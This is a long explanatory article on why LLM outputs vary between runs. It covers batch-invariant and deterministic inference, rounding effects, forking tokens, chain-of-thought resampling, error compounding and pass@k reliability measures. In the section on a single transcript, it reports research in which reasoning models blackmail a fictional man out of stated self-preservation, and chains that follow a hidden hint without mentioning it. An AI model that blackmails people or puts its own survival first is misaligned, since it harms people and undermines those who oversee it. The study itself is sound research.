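Near ties are uncommon, but a long answer has many points where one can occur. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens per answer. The answers included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

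Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The eight "New York City" runs produced at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variety came from the other 992 runs diverging later.

When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement changed nothing the network had learned, so we can infer little about the network from the 80 different texts, except that it sometimes scored its top candidate tokens almost equally.

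In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server with changing batches, and compared the two versions of each 512-token answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. But once one token differed, the rest of most pairs diverged almost at once, because every later token depends on the text before it.

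### Which probabilities move most

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how rounding affects token probabilities. They ran each general-knowledge question 50 times alongside varying sets of other questions, using four models and four types of GPU, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts first diverged. Rounding had the most effect on probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly changed those close to 0 or 1.

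The logits themselves varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. A small change d in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p × (1 − p) × d. For a change of 0.125, that gives:

| Probability before | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 0.1 percentage points |

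The pattern was much the same for all the models and GPUs, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the constants fixed in training). Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because some have more uncertain tokens or write longer answers. They also suggest that users could estimate the risk from the token probabilities of a single run.

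For greedy decoding, the gap between the top two tokens would be the useful number. A token with probability 0.6 is in the sensitive range, but if the next most likely token has probability 0.3, their logits differ by about 0.69, and a change of 0.125 would not reverse their order.

Fu and colleagues also expect rounding to have a noticeable effect on text at temperatures above zero. This is plausible for a single run with a fixed seed, because a slightly different probability can make the same random number select a different token. But when each run uses fresh random numbers, changing a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.53 has little effect compared with the random draw.

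At temperature 0.7, Yuan and colleagues' results are mixed on whether accuracy varies less across setups in FP32 than in BF16. They averaged each model's accuracy on competition maths over repeated runs in each of six setups. On a 500-problem test with four runs per problem, the averages were closer together in FP32 for all four models. On a 30-problem test with 64 runs, one model's averages varied more in FP32. One reading is that rounding mostly undoes the effect of the seed, so each setup gets a fresh sample from nearly the same distribution.

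### Differences between machines

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared each model's runs at temperature zero across 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs working together, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated each configuration in BF16, FP32 and FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps three more bits of precision than BF16.

The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Each figure is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. For length, they calculated a standard deviation for each problem and then averaged these.

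| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

(The paper prints some of the zeros as numbers like 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which are themselves rounding errors.)

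The first two are reasoning models, and their outputs varied far more. In BF16, the 12 texts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first diverged at around token 46 on average, which left thousands of tokens for the difference to grow. The lengths are not fully comparable, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other two only 2,048.

One AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points means that the best and worst of the 12 configurations differed by at least six problems out of 30. A researcher who tested two models on different machines could easily mistake a gap that large for a difference in ability.

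The small test exaggerates the problem, though. On the 500-problem test, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, which was small even for 2025, and they are now well out of date. Larger or newer models might vary less in accuracy if they solve the same problems even when their reasoning differs between runs.

FP32 nearly eliminated the variation, but not on every test. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's still differed somewhere between configurations, although accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point. FP32 also roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory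 than full FP32 and was almost as stable.

Yuan and colleagues measured variation between configurations, which Qi and colleagues distinguish from variation between repeats in the same configuration. These figures therefore don't show how much a user's answers would vary on one service. If the user sends a question twice, both requests may well run on the same type and number of GPUs, with only the batch changing. The 80 texts about Feynman are the better guide to this case.

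Outputs can vary even when the batch size is fixed, because the lengths of the other prompts can also change how the routines divide the work. Qi and colleagues kept the batch size constant and changed only the other requests. With ordinary batching, just 52.6% of pairs of runs produced the same text.

Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less variation. However, they measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring requests on one GPU, which is closer to what happens when an ordinary user repeats a call.

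### Batch-invariant routines

To make a model batch-invariant, programmers have to fix the order of additions within every sum in the forward pass. Thinking Machines identified three operations that need changing.

**Normalization** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token to keep the values in a manageable range. This requires adding up the squares of all the numbers in the list. A routine normally gives each list to one core, but with a small batch it may split a list between several cores to avoid leaving some idle. The batch-invariant version never splits a list, even when this leaves cores idle.

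Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. Each number in the result is a sum of many products. For small batches, the standard routines often split these sums between cores, and they may also switch to chip instructions that add the numbers in a different order. The batch-invariant version divides the work the same way and uses the same instructions for every batch size.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because each new token requires sums over all the tokens before it, and computing these sums without splitting them can be very slow for a long text. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard routine might split the work into four pieces of 250 tokens, one per core, then use a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. If it always uses pieces of 256 tokens, 1,000 tokens make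 three full pieces and one of 232, however many cores are free. The order of addition must also stay the same whether the server processes a long prompt all at once or in parts.

Making outputs deterministic slows the server down. In Thinking Machines' test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the company's first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention routine. The company described its version as a demonstration and said it had not put much effort into making it faster.

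Later measurements vary a lot, partly because the teams used different software. Gond and colleagues found that deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Qi and colleagues found that deterministic mode in vLLM, another such program, more than doubled the running time, and Zhao and colleagues found that it produced up to 74% fewer tokens per second. All three teams were promoting alternatives, so they had some reason to emphasise the slowdown.

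### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant routines slow down every request in a batch even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In their test with 11 simultaneous requests, making one of them deterministic reduced the server's total output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

The system LLM-42 lets the server generate text at full speed, then checks the text before users see it. After every few dozen tokens, it runs the network over them again in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. Checking is much faster than generating because the tokens already exist and the network can process them all at once. If the check produces a different token, the system keeps the checked token, discards everything after it and continues from there. When one of 11 requests was checked this way, the server produced 911 tokens per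 second.

This works well only if mismatches are rare. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens generated by Qwen3-8B and 45% of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding error may sometimes send a token to different experts, which would change the calculation much more than the rounding error itself. In their test, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant routines when every request needed a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues, using a smaller model and different software, had found LLM-42 faster on most of their workloads.

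Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Most standard routines treat every place in a batch of a given size alike, so a request's place and the other requests in the batch don't affect its output. The dummy tokens waste little computation on a busy server but a great deal on a quiet one. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant routines when the batch had more than 64 places.

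The test of whether CoRun is deterministic covered only eight output tokens per prompt, and the Feynman answers didn't diverge until token 103. But the test also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, which is far more sensitive than comparing text.

The BlockLock system from Qi and colleagues fixes the batch size and the space reserved for each prompt, but lets the server process several prompts together. In all their tests of the main version, every protected answer matched. The extra time was small for short prompts but reached 12% for some long ones and 44% on a sample of code-editing requests, where the reserved space probably fitted the prompts badly. They haven't tested it on mixture-of-experts models.

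None of these methods helps if the number of GPUs changes. Large models often run on several GPUs that each calculate part of a sum, so using four instead of two changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a fixed seed on one, two, four and eight GPUs, at three batch sizes each. On AIME'24 problems, the 12 configurations produced 12 different texts on average with ordinary routines, and still produced 7.87 with batch-invariant ones.

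Their solution is to add numbers in a fixed tree of pairs. Eight numbers, for example, always add up as ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)). One GPU can do the whole sum, two can take half each, and four can take one pair each, but the brackets stay in the same places. With this method, all 12 configurations produced the same text for every problem.

| Method | What can change without affecting the output | Reported speed |
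|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines (Thinking Machines) | Other requests and batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Other requests and batch size | 2% fewer tokens per second with one protected request in 11 |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | Other requests, up to a fixed maximum number | 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant routines |
| BlockLock, main version (Qi and colleagues) | Content and length of other requests, but not batch size | 5% to 7% more time than standard vLLM on short prompts |
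| Tree-based routines (Zhang and colleagues) | Other requests, batch size and number of GPUs | 22% to 63% more time than standard routines |

### Why developers pay for determinism

Much of the demand for these systems comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and the developer's software adjusts it to make the successful ones more likely. One program usually generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities, but rounding makes the two sets of probabilities differ. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model's performance collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs match exactly prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on school maths problems and reached 73% accuracy with exactly matching programs, 68% with batch-invariant routines alone and 60% with neither.

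DeepSeek-AI built batch invariance into its V4 models' software from the start, for both training and normal operation. For attention, it wrote two routines that add numbers in the same order. One gives each text to a single group of cores, and the other spreads a text over several groups when too little work is left to keep the chip busy. For matrix multiplication, it mostly stopped splitting sums, and it reports that other improvements made its routines as fast as the usual split versions in most major cases. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the total overhead as minimal. If that is right, much of the slowdown other teams measured came from unoptimised software rather than from determinism itself.

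## How one different token changes a chain of thought

Each sampled token becomes part of the network's later input, so one different token can change the rest of a chain of thought. This can happen whether the sampler drew the token at random or rounding decided between two nearly tied tokens at temperature zero.

Changing one token often has little effect on a chain of thought. A model that writes "so" instead of "therefore" will usually go on to make the same argument. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where one token changes the answer. A model asked to name the British head of state might start by writing the current year. If it writes 2021, it will probably answer "Queen Elizabeth", and if it writes 2024, "King Charles". Both answers follow correctly from the year, so they differ only because of that token.

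*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a small change matters, although it tested changes to the prompt rather than to the chain of thought. Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, answered school maths questions with one seemingly unimportant word in each question blocked. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of cases, as judged by a language model, and the final answer changed in 23.0%. Wrong answers became right (13.5%) more often than right answers became wrong (4.6%). The word stayed blocked for the whole response, so this was probably a bigger disturbance than one different token.

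### Resampling a chain of thought

To measure a sentence's effect in a chain of thought, researchers have the model write many continuations from just before the sentence and many from just after it, then compare how often each final answer appears. Comparing only two transcripts can't show whether the sentence mattered, because the random draws after it also differ.

One of the questions in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit converts to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 converts to 0110, and a leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. Suppose a chain of thought contains the sentence "I should check for leading zeros", and resampling gives these (invented) results:

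| Where the continuations start | Runs | Runs answering 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sentence | 100 | 50 |
| After the sentence | 100 | 90 |

The sentence raises the chance of answering 19 from 50% to 90%. With 100 runs, the typical random error is five percentage points or less, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The comparison still understates the effect, because some of the runs that start before the sentence will write it anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 runs do, and 36 of those (90%) answer 19. The other 60 answer 19 only 14 times (23%). The sentence's effect is therefore the difference between 23% and 90%.

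Bogdan and colleagues make this correction by using embeddings to exclude continuations that begin with a similar sentence. They measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = p_1 ln(p_1 / q_1) + p_2 ln(p_2 / q_2) + …

Here p_i is the share of runs that give answer i without the sentence, and q_i is the share with it. D is zero when p_i equals q_i for every answer. With all answers other than 19 grouped into one category, D is 0.51 before the correction and 1.25 after it.

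The method was applied to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work affected the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. A simpler test, in which the chain is cut off and the model has to answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. The two results are compatible because the model may need a calculation to reach its answer, but will almost certainly do it once it has written the plan. The effects would probably be smaller on problems that the model nearly always gets right.

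### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues looked for individual tokens with large effects, which they call forking tokens. They took GPT-3.5's greedy answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they generated 30 continuations from each of up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. This took about a million tokens per answer. They used a statistical test to find abrupt changes in the mix of final answers.

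| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Coin-flip puzzles | 0% |
| Stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |
| School maths | 27% |
| Multiple-choice maths | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same date in a different year. The model then added a false claim about Sara's films that fitted the mistake.

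In answering a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit of the result, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model may have written 9.8 because it is the well-known figure for gravitational acceleration on Earth.

Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In one maths problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may settle their answers as they write rather than plan them. They point out that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" would not normally change the rest of the story to fit.

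The original study probably made the process look more erratic than it is, because with 30 continuations, random error can easily move a percentage by nine points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations per option on 100 exam questions, and 1,000 on a few. Most of the fluctuation disappeared. The mix of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with occasional sharp changes between them. The paper's analysis of the largest changes, where at least 20% of the probability moved between answers in one step, covers only 21 questions. It also used two eight-billion-parameter models and fairly short answers, so longer chains could behave differently.

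A different token also matters less once the answer has settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often move from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the chain of thought ends. Stopping at that step shortened the chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. Two chains can therefore differ greatly after that step and still give the same answer.

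### Uncertain tokens in reasoning models

A cheaper way to look for forks is to measure how uncertain the network is about each token. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_V ln p_V)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote at temperature 1 while solving competition maths problems. For about half of them, it was below 0.01, meaning one token was almost certain. For only 20%, it was above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

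The most uncertain tokens were often words that can change the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". The least uncertain were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Lowering the temperature only at the uncertain tokens reduced maths scores more than lowering it only at the rest. This comparison is a little unfair, because a lower temperature hardly affects a token that was already almost certain.

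Wang and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained models on maths with reinforcement learning, but updated them using only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher on the AIME'25 problems than when it was updated using every token, while Qwen3-8B did about as well either way. Using only the other 80% gave much worse results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a small test of 2,048 token positions, where the most uncertain 10% accounted for 70.3% of the change that training produced.

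However, an uncertain token isn't necessarily a fork. A choice between "so" and "thus" may have high entropy and no effect on the answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that token entropy mixes several kinds of uncertainty, and finds that it doesn't consistently track performance. Forks also don't always occur at words like "wait". The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) most often branched at variables, digits and symbols such as "=". On one set of problems, 83% of its branch points fell within or just after an important step.

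The opening word of a chain can affect its length more than its accuracy. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced "Okay" or "Alright" with "First" in chains from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one setting, the average length of the remaining reasoning fell from 2,759 tokens to 2,086, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 83.7%. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that varying the opening words also produced large changes in accuracy, so the effect probably depends on the model and the problems.

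### Why one transcript is not enough

A single chain of thought doesn't show which of its sentences influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading reading just one can be, using a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair. The chains of thought include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which suggest that self-preservation is the motive.

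The researchers collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Because a model may express a removed idea again later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole chain, and counted the attempts. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in an evenly balanced yes-or-no choice. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence.

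This is good evidence that the self-preservation sentences didn't cause the decision. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because the scenario in the prompt could influence the network without the model writing about it.

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point in the chain had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments that insert handwritten text can therefore make a chain of thought look less influential than it is.

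A further experiment shows that an answer can change gradually rather than at a single point. The researchers gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and chose chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations each time. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose steadily as the copied portion grew. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it may have worked partly by making the model reconsider less.

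### What the model would have written

Resampling uses new random numbers for each continuation, so it measures what a model tends to write after a change. Researchers disagree about whether it can also show what the model would have written in a particular run if the prompt or an earlier token had been different.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that isolating the effect of one changed token requires reusing the same random numbers. In their example, a model's output gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and runs the model again, the next sentence may differ because of the new colour or because of new random numbers. Their method records the random number generator's state at each token and reuses it after the change.

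In one experiment, a language model regenerated a story about a sea captain after her name was changed from Lyra to Maeve. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, the opening stayed the same, but the plot changed later and the captain was reunited with a lost love. Since the random numbers were the same in that case, the new name must have caused the difference.

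*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for text whose sampling noise nobody recorded. The method infers noise that could have produced the text, then uses that noise to generate what an altered version of the model would have written.

Both methods use Gumbel noise, and a different sampler can give a different answer. Suppose a sampler uses probability intervals, and a change to the prompt alters the probabilities of three tokens:

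| Token | Original probability | Original interval | New probability | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 to 1 |

A random number of 0.58 selects B with the original prompt and C with the new one, even though B's probability rose more than C's. With Gumbel noise, a run that originally chose B would choose it again. That method switches to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's, a property called counterfactual stability. Both samplers produce each token with the right probability, so we can't tell from ordinary outputs which gives the "true" alternative. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other choices are possible, and defend Gumbel noise partly by its long use in models of human decisions.

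Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this is necessary. To find out what a model might have written with another prompt, one can run it on that prompt, several times if necessary. Beckers imagines a sampler that takes its seed from the clock. If the noise mattered, what the model would have written could depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday, which is irrelevant. Beckers therefore treats each draw as truly random, so the original output gives no information about what a different prompt would have produced.

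When 1,000 outputs are equally likely under both prompts, counterfactual stability guarantees that the original output would have appeared again, while Beckers's method gives each output a 1-in-1,000 chance. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) raises the related concern that reusing the noise always makes the originally observed token more likely. Beckers accepts that staying close to the original output is sometimes useful, and shows how to require it by filtering the possible outputs, without access to the sampler.

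Reusing the noise is better for tracing how a changed name affected one story, since it removes unrelated variation. Running the model with new noise is better for finding out how a changed prompt affects its answers in general, which is usually what matters when judging its reasoning. It is also the only practical option for most users of commercial models.

### Whether errors compound

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that generating text one token at a time makes errors inevitable in long answers. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese notes page, preserves the original wording. If each token has a probability e of leaving the "tree" of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

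(1 − e)^n

With an error probability of e = 0.001 per token, about 37% of chains stay correct for n = 1,000 tokens, and fewer than one in 20,000 do for 10,000 tokens. In September 2025, LeCun was still arguing that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

A model with greedy decoding also builds its answer one token at a time and can also make mistakes, so this isn't an argument against random sampling. Changing the temperature may change e, but the formula stays the same.

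The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never recovers. LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The assumption about recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token but, once wrong, corrects the mistake with probability 0.05 at each token. In the long run, it will be on track 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98% of the time.

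One could reply that a mistake the model later corrects never took the model out of the tree of correct answers. Then e includes only errors that the model can't recover from, and nobody can estimate it by counting mistakes in the text. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) similarly distinguishes the algebra, which is sound, from whether real systems behave this way, which is an empirical question.

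There is evidence that models can recover from a disrupted chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still reach the right answer after researchers altered or removed one important step, because chains of thought contain so much repetition that the other steps were enough. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that quality declines with length, but its proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so it can't settle whether models correct themselves.

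If errors aren't independent, the chance of an error-free answer can be higher or lower than the independent estimate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens. That concentration alone doesn't improve the odds. If 50 key tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 2% chance of error and the rest have none, the answer has a 36% chance of being error-free, almost the same as before. The improvement comes from the paper's further assumption that key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. If a 10,000-token answer had only 158 of them, its chance of being error-free would be about 4%, which is still low but far better than one in 20,000.

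Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and this happened to larger models too. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than the formula predicts, and that accuracy often dropped sharply between 10 and 300 items.

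In Sinha and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely, and the models could handle far more steps in one response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. To complete 2,100 steps even half the time, a model that never corrected itself would have to make fewer than one error in 3,000 steps. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may handle more.

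Under LeCun's assumptions, small reductions in the error rate also greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. A model with error rate e has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps when e is 1% and 693 when e is 0.1%. The formula therefore predicts that a model with any fixed error rate will eventually fail, but it sets no particular limit on the length of a useful chain of thought.

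## What repeated runs on one question show about ability

Suppose two models each score 50% on a test of yes-or-no questions. Model A is right every time on half of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. Model B is right half the time on every question, as if it were tossing a coin. A single run of the test can't distinguish them, but five runs can:

| Measure over five runs | Model A | Model B |
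|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Questions with the same answer in all five runs | 100% | 6% |
| Questions with at least one right answer | 50% | 97% |
| Questions with five right answers | 50% | 3% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The agreement rate, in the second row, is the share of questions on which every run gives the same final answer, right or wrong. The last two rows show pass@5 and pass^5, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

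*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, splits the agreement rate into pass^k (the share of questions that all runs answer correctly) and the share on which all runs give the same wrong answer. For Model A, each part is 50%. A model whose runs agree on every question could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

### Five runs of one question

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly in each run, and each run uses fresh random numbers, then

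pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

These are the results of five runs on a question with two possible answers:

| Outcome | p = 60% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run is right | 99% | 92% |
| The majority is right | 68% | 32% |
| All five are right | 8% | 1% |
| All five agree | 9% | 9% |

The same model could score 99%, 68%, 60% or 8% on the same question, depending on the measure. The two columns have the same agreement rate because swapping the right and wrong answers doesn't change how often runs match.

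Researchers don't know p, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k, for c successes in N runs:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five runs form ten pairs. If three of the runs succeed, only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%.

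Even 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's success rate on a single question. A model with an 86% success rate has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, and a model with a 14% success rate has the same chance of failing in all 20. In the studies below, "always right" and "never right" therefore mean only that the observed runs included no exceptions.

### When one success shows ability

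A success in one of several runs shows that the model, with its sampler, can produce a right answer. It is weaker evidence of ability when the answer is easy to guess. On a question with four options, random guessing would succeed at least once in ten runs 94% of the time. Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o four-option college maths questions, and it was right at least once in ten runs on 88% of them, which by itself is very little evidence of mathematical ability.

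A right answer is much better evidence of ability when guessing is very unlikely to work. Akimitsu's economics problems mostly needed several steps of calculation. Across about 2,150 combinations of model and problem, average accuracy without the irrelevant passage was 60%, but in about 80% of combinations the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. So models were able to solve many of the problems they usually got wrong.

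*SWE Atlas* (2026), a test for coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, makes the same distinction. It uses pass@3 to measure capability and pass^3 to measure reliability, and pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

Pass@k describes a model as it is now. Training can make the model's occasional successes more frequent, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits performance after training.

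### Equal accuracy with different reliability

Real models show a less extreme form of the contrast between Models A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The model talked to a simulated customer, looked up records and changed them. A program compared the final database with the intended result and counted any missing, wrong or extra change as failure. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

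| Model | Average success | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

(The last column comes from the counts of tasks. Li and colleagues' own estimates of pass^20 are a little higher for some models, such as 17.6% for Kimi K3, because they give partial credit for tasks that a model nearly always completed.)

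GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average. Kimi K3's result varied between runs on 408 tasks, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra, but it also completed more tasks at least once, 476 compared with 360. Treating variation as a sign of inability would therefore underrate Kimi K3. These tasks are very hard to complete by luck, since they typically required several correct changes to the records.

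A model's average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 50,000. It did so on almost half of the tasks because its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do reliably.

Some of the variation came from outside the models. The simulated customer was another language model run at a temperature of 0.3, so its wording changed from run to run, and technical errors counted as failures. These figures measure reliability across slightly different conversations, which is closer to real use than repeating an identical prompt. However, they probably overstate how much the models themselves varied.

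*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight runs per task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded 29% of the time, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight runs on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 69% of the time. It succeeded at least once on 87% of tasks and in all eight runs on 44%.

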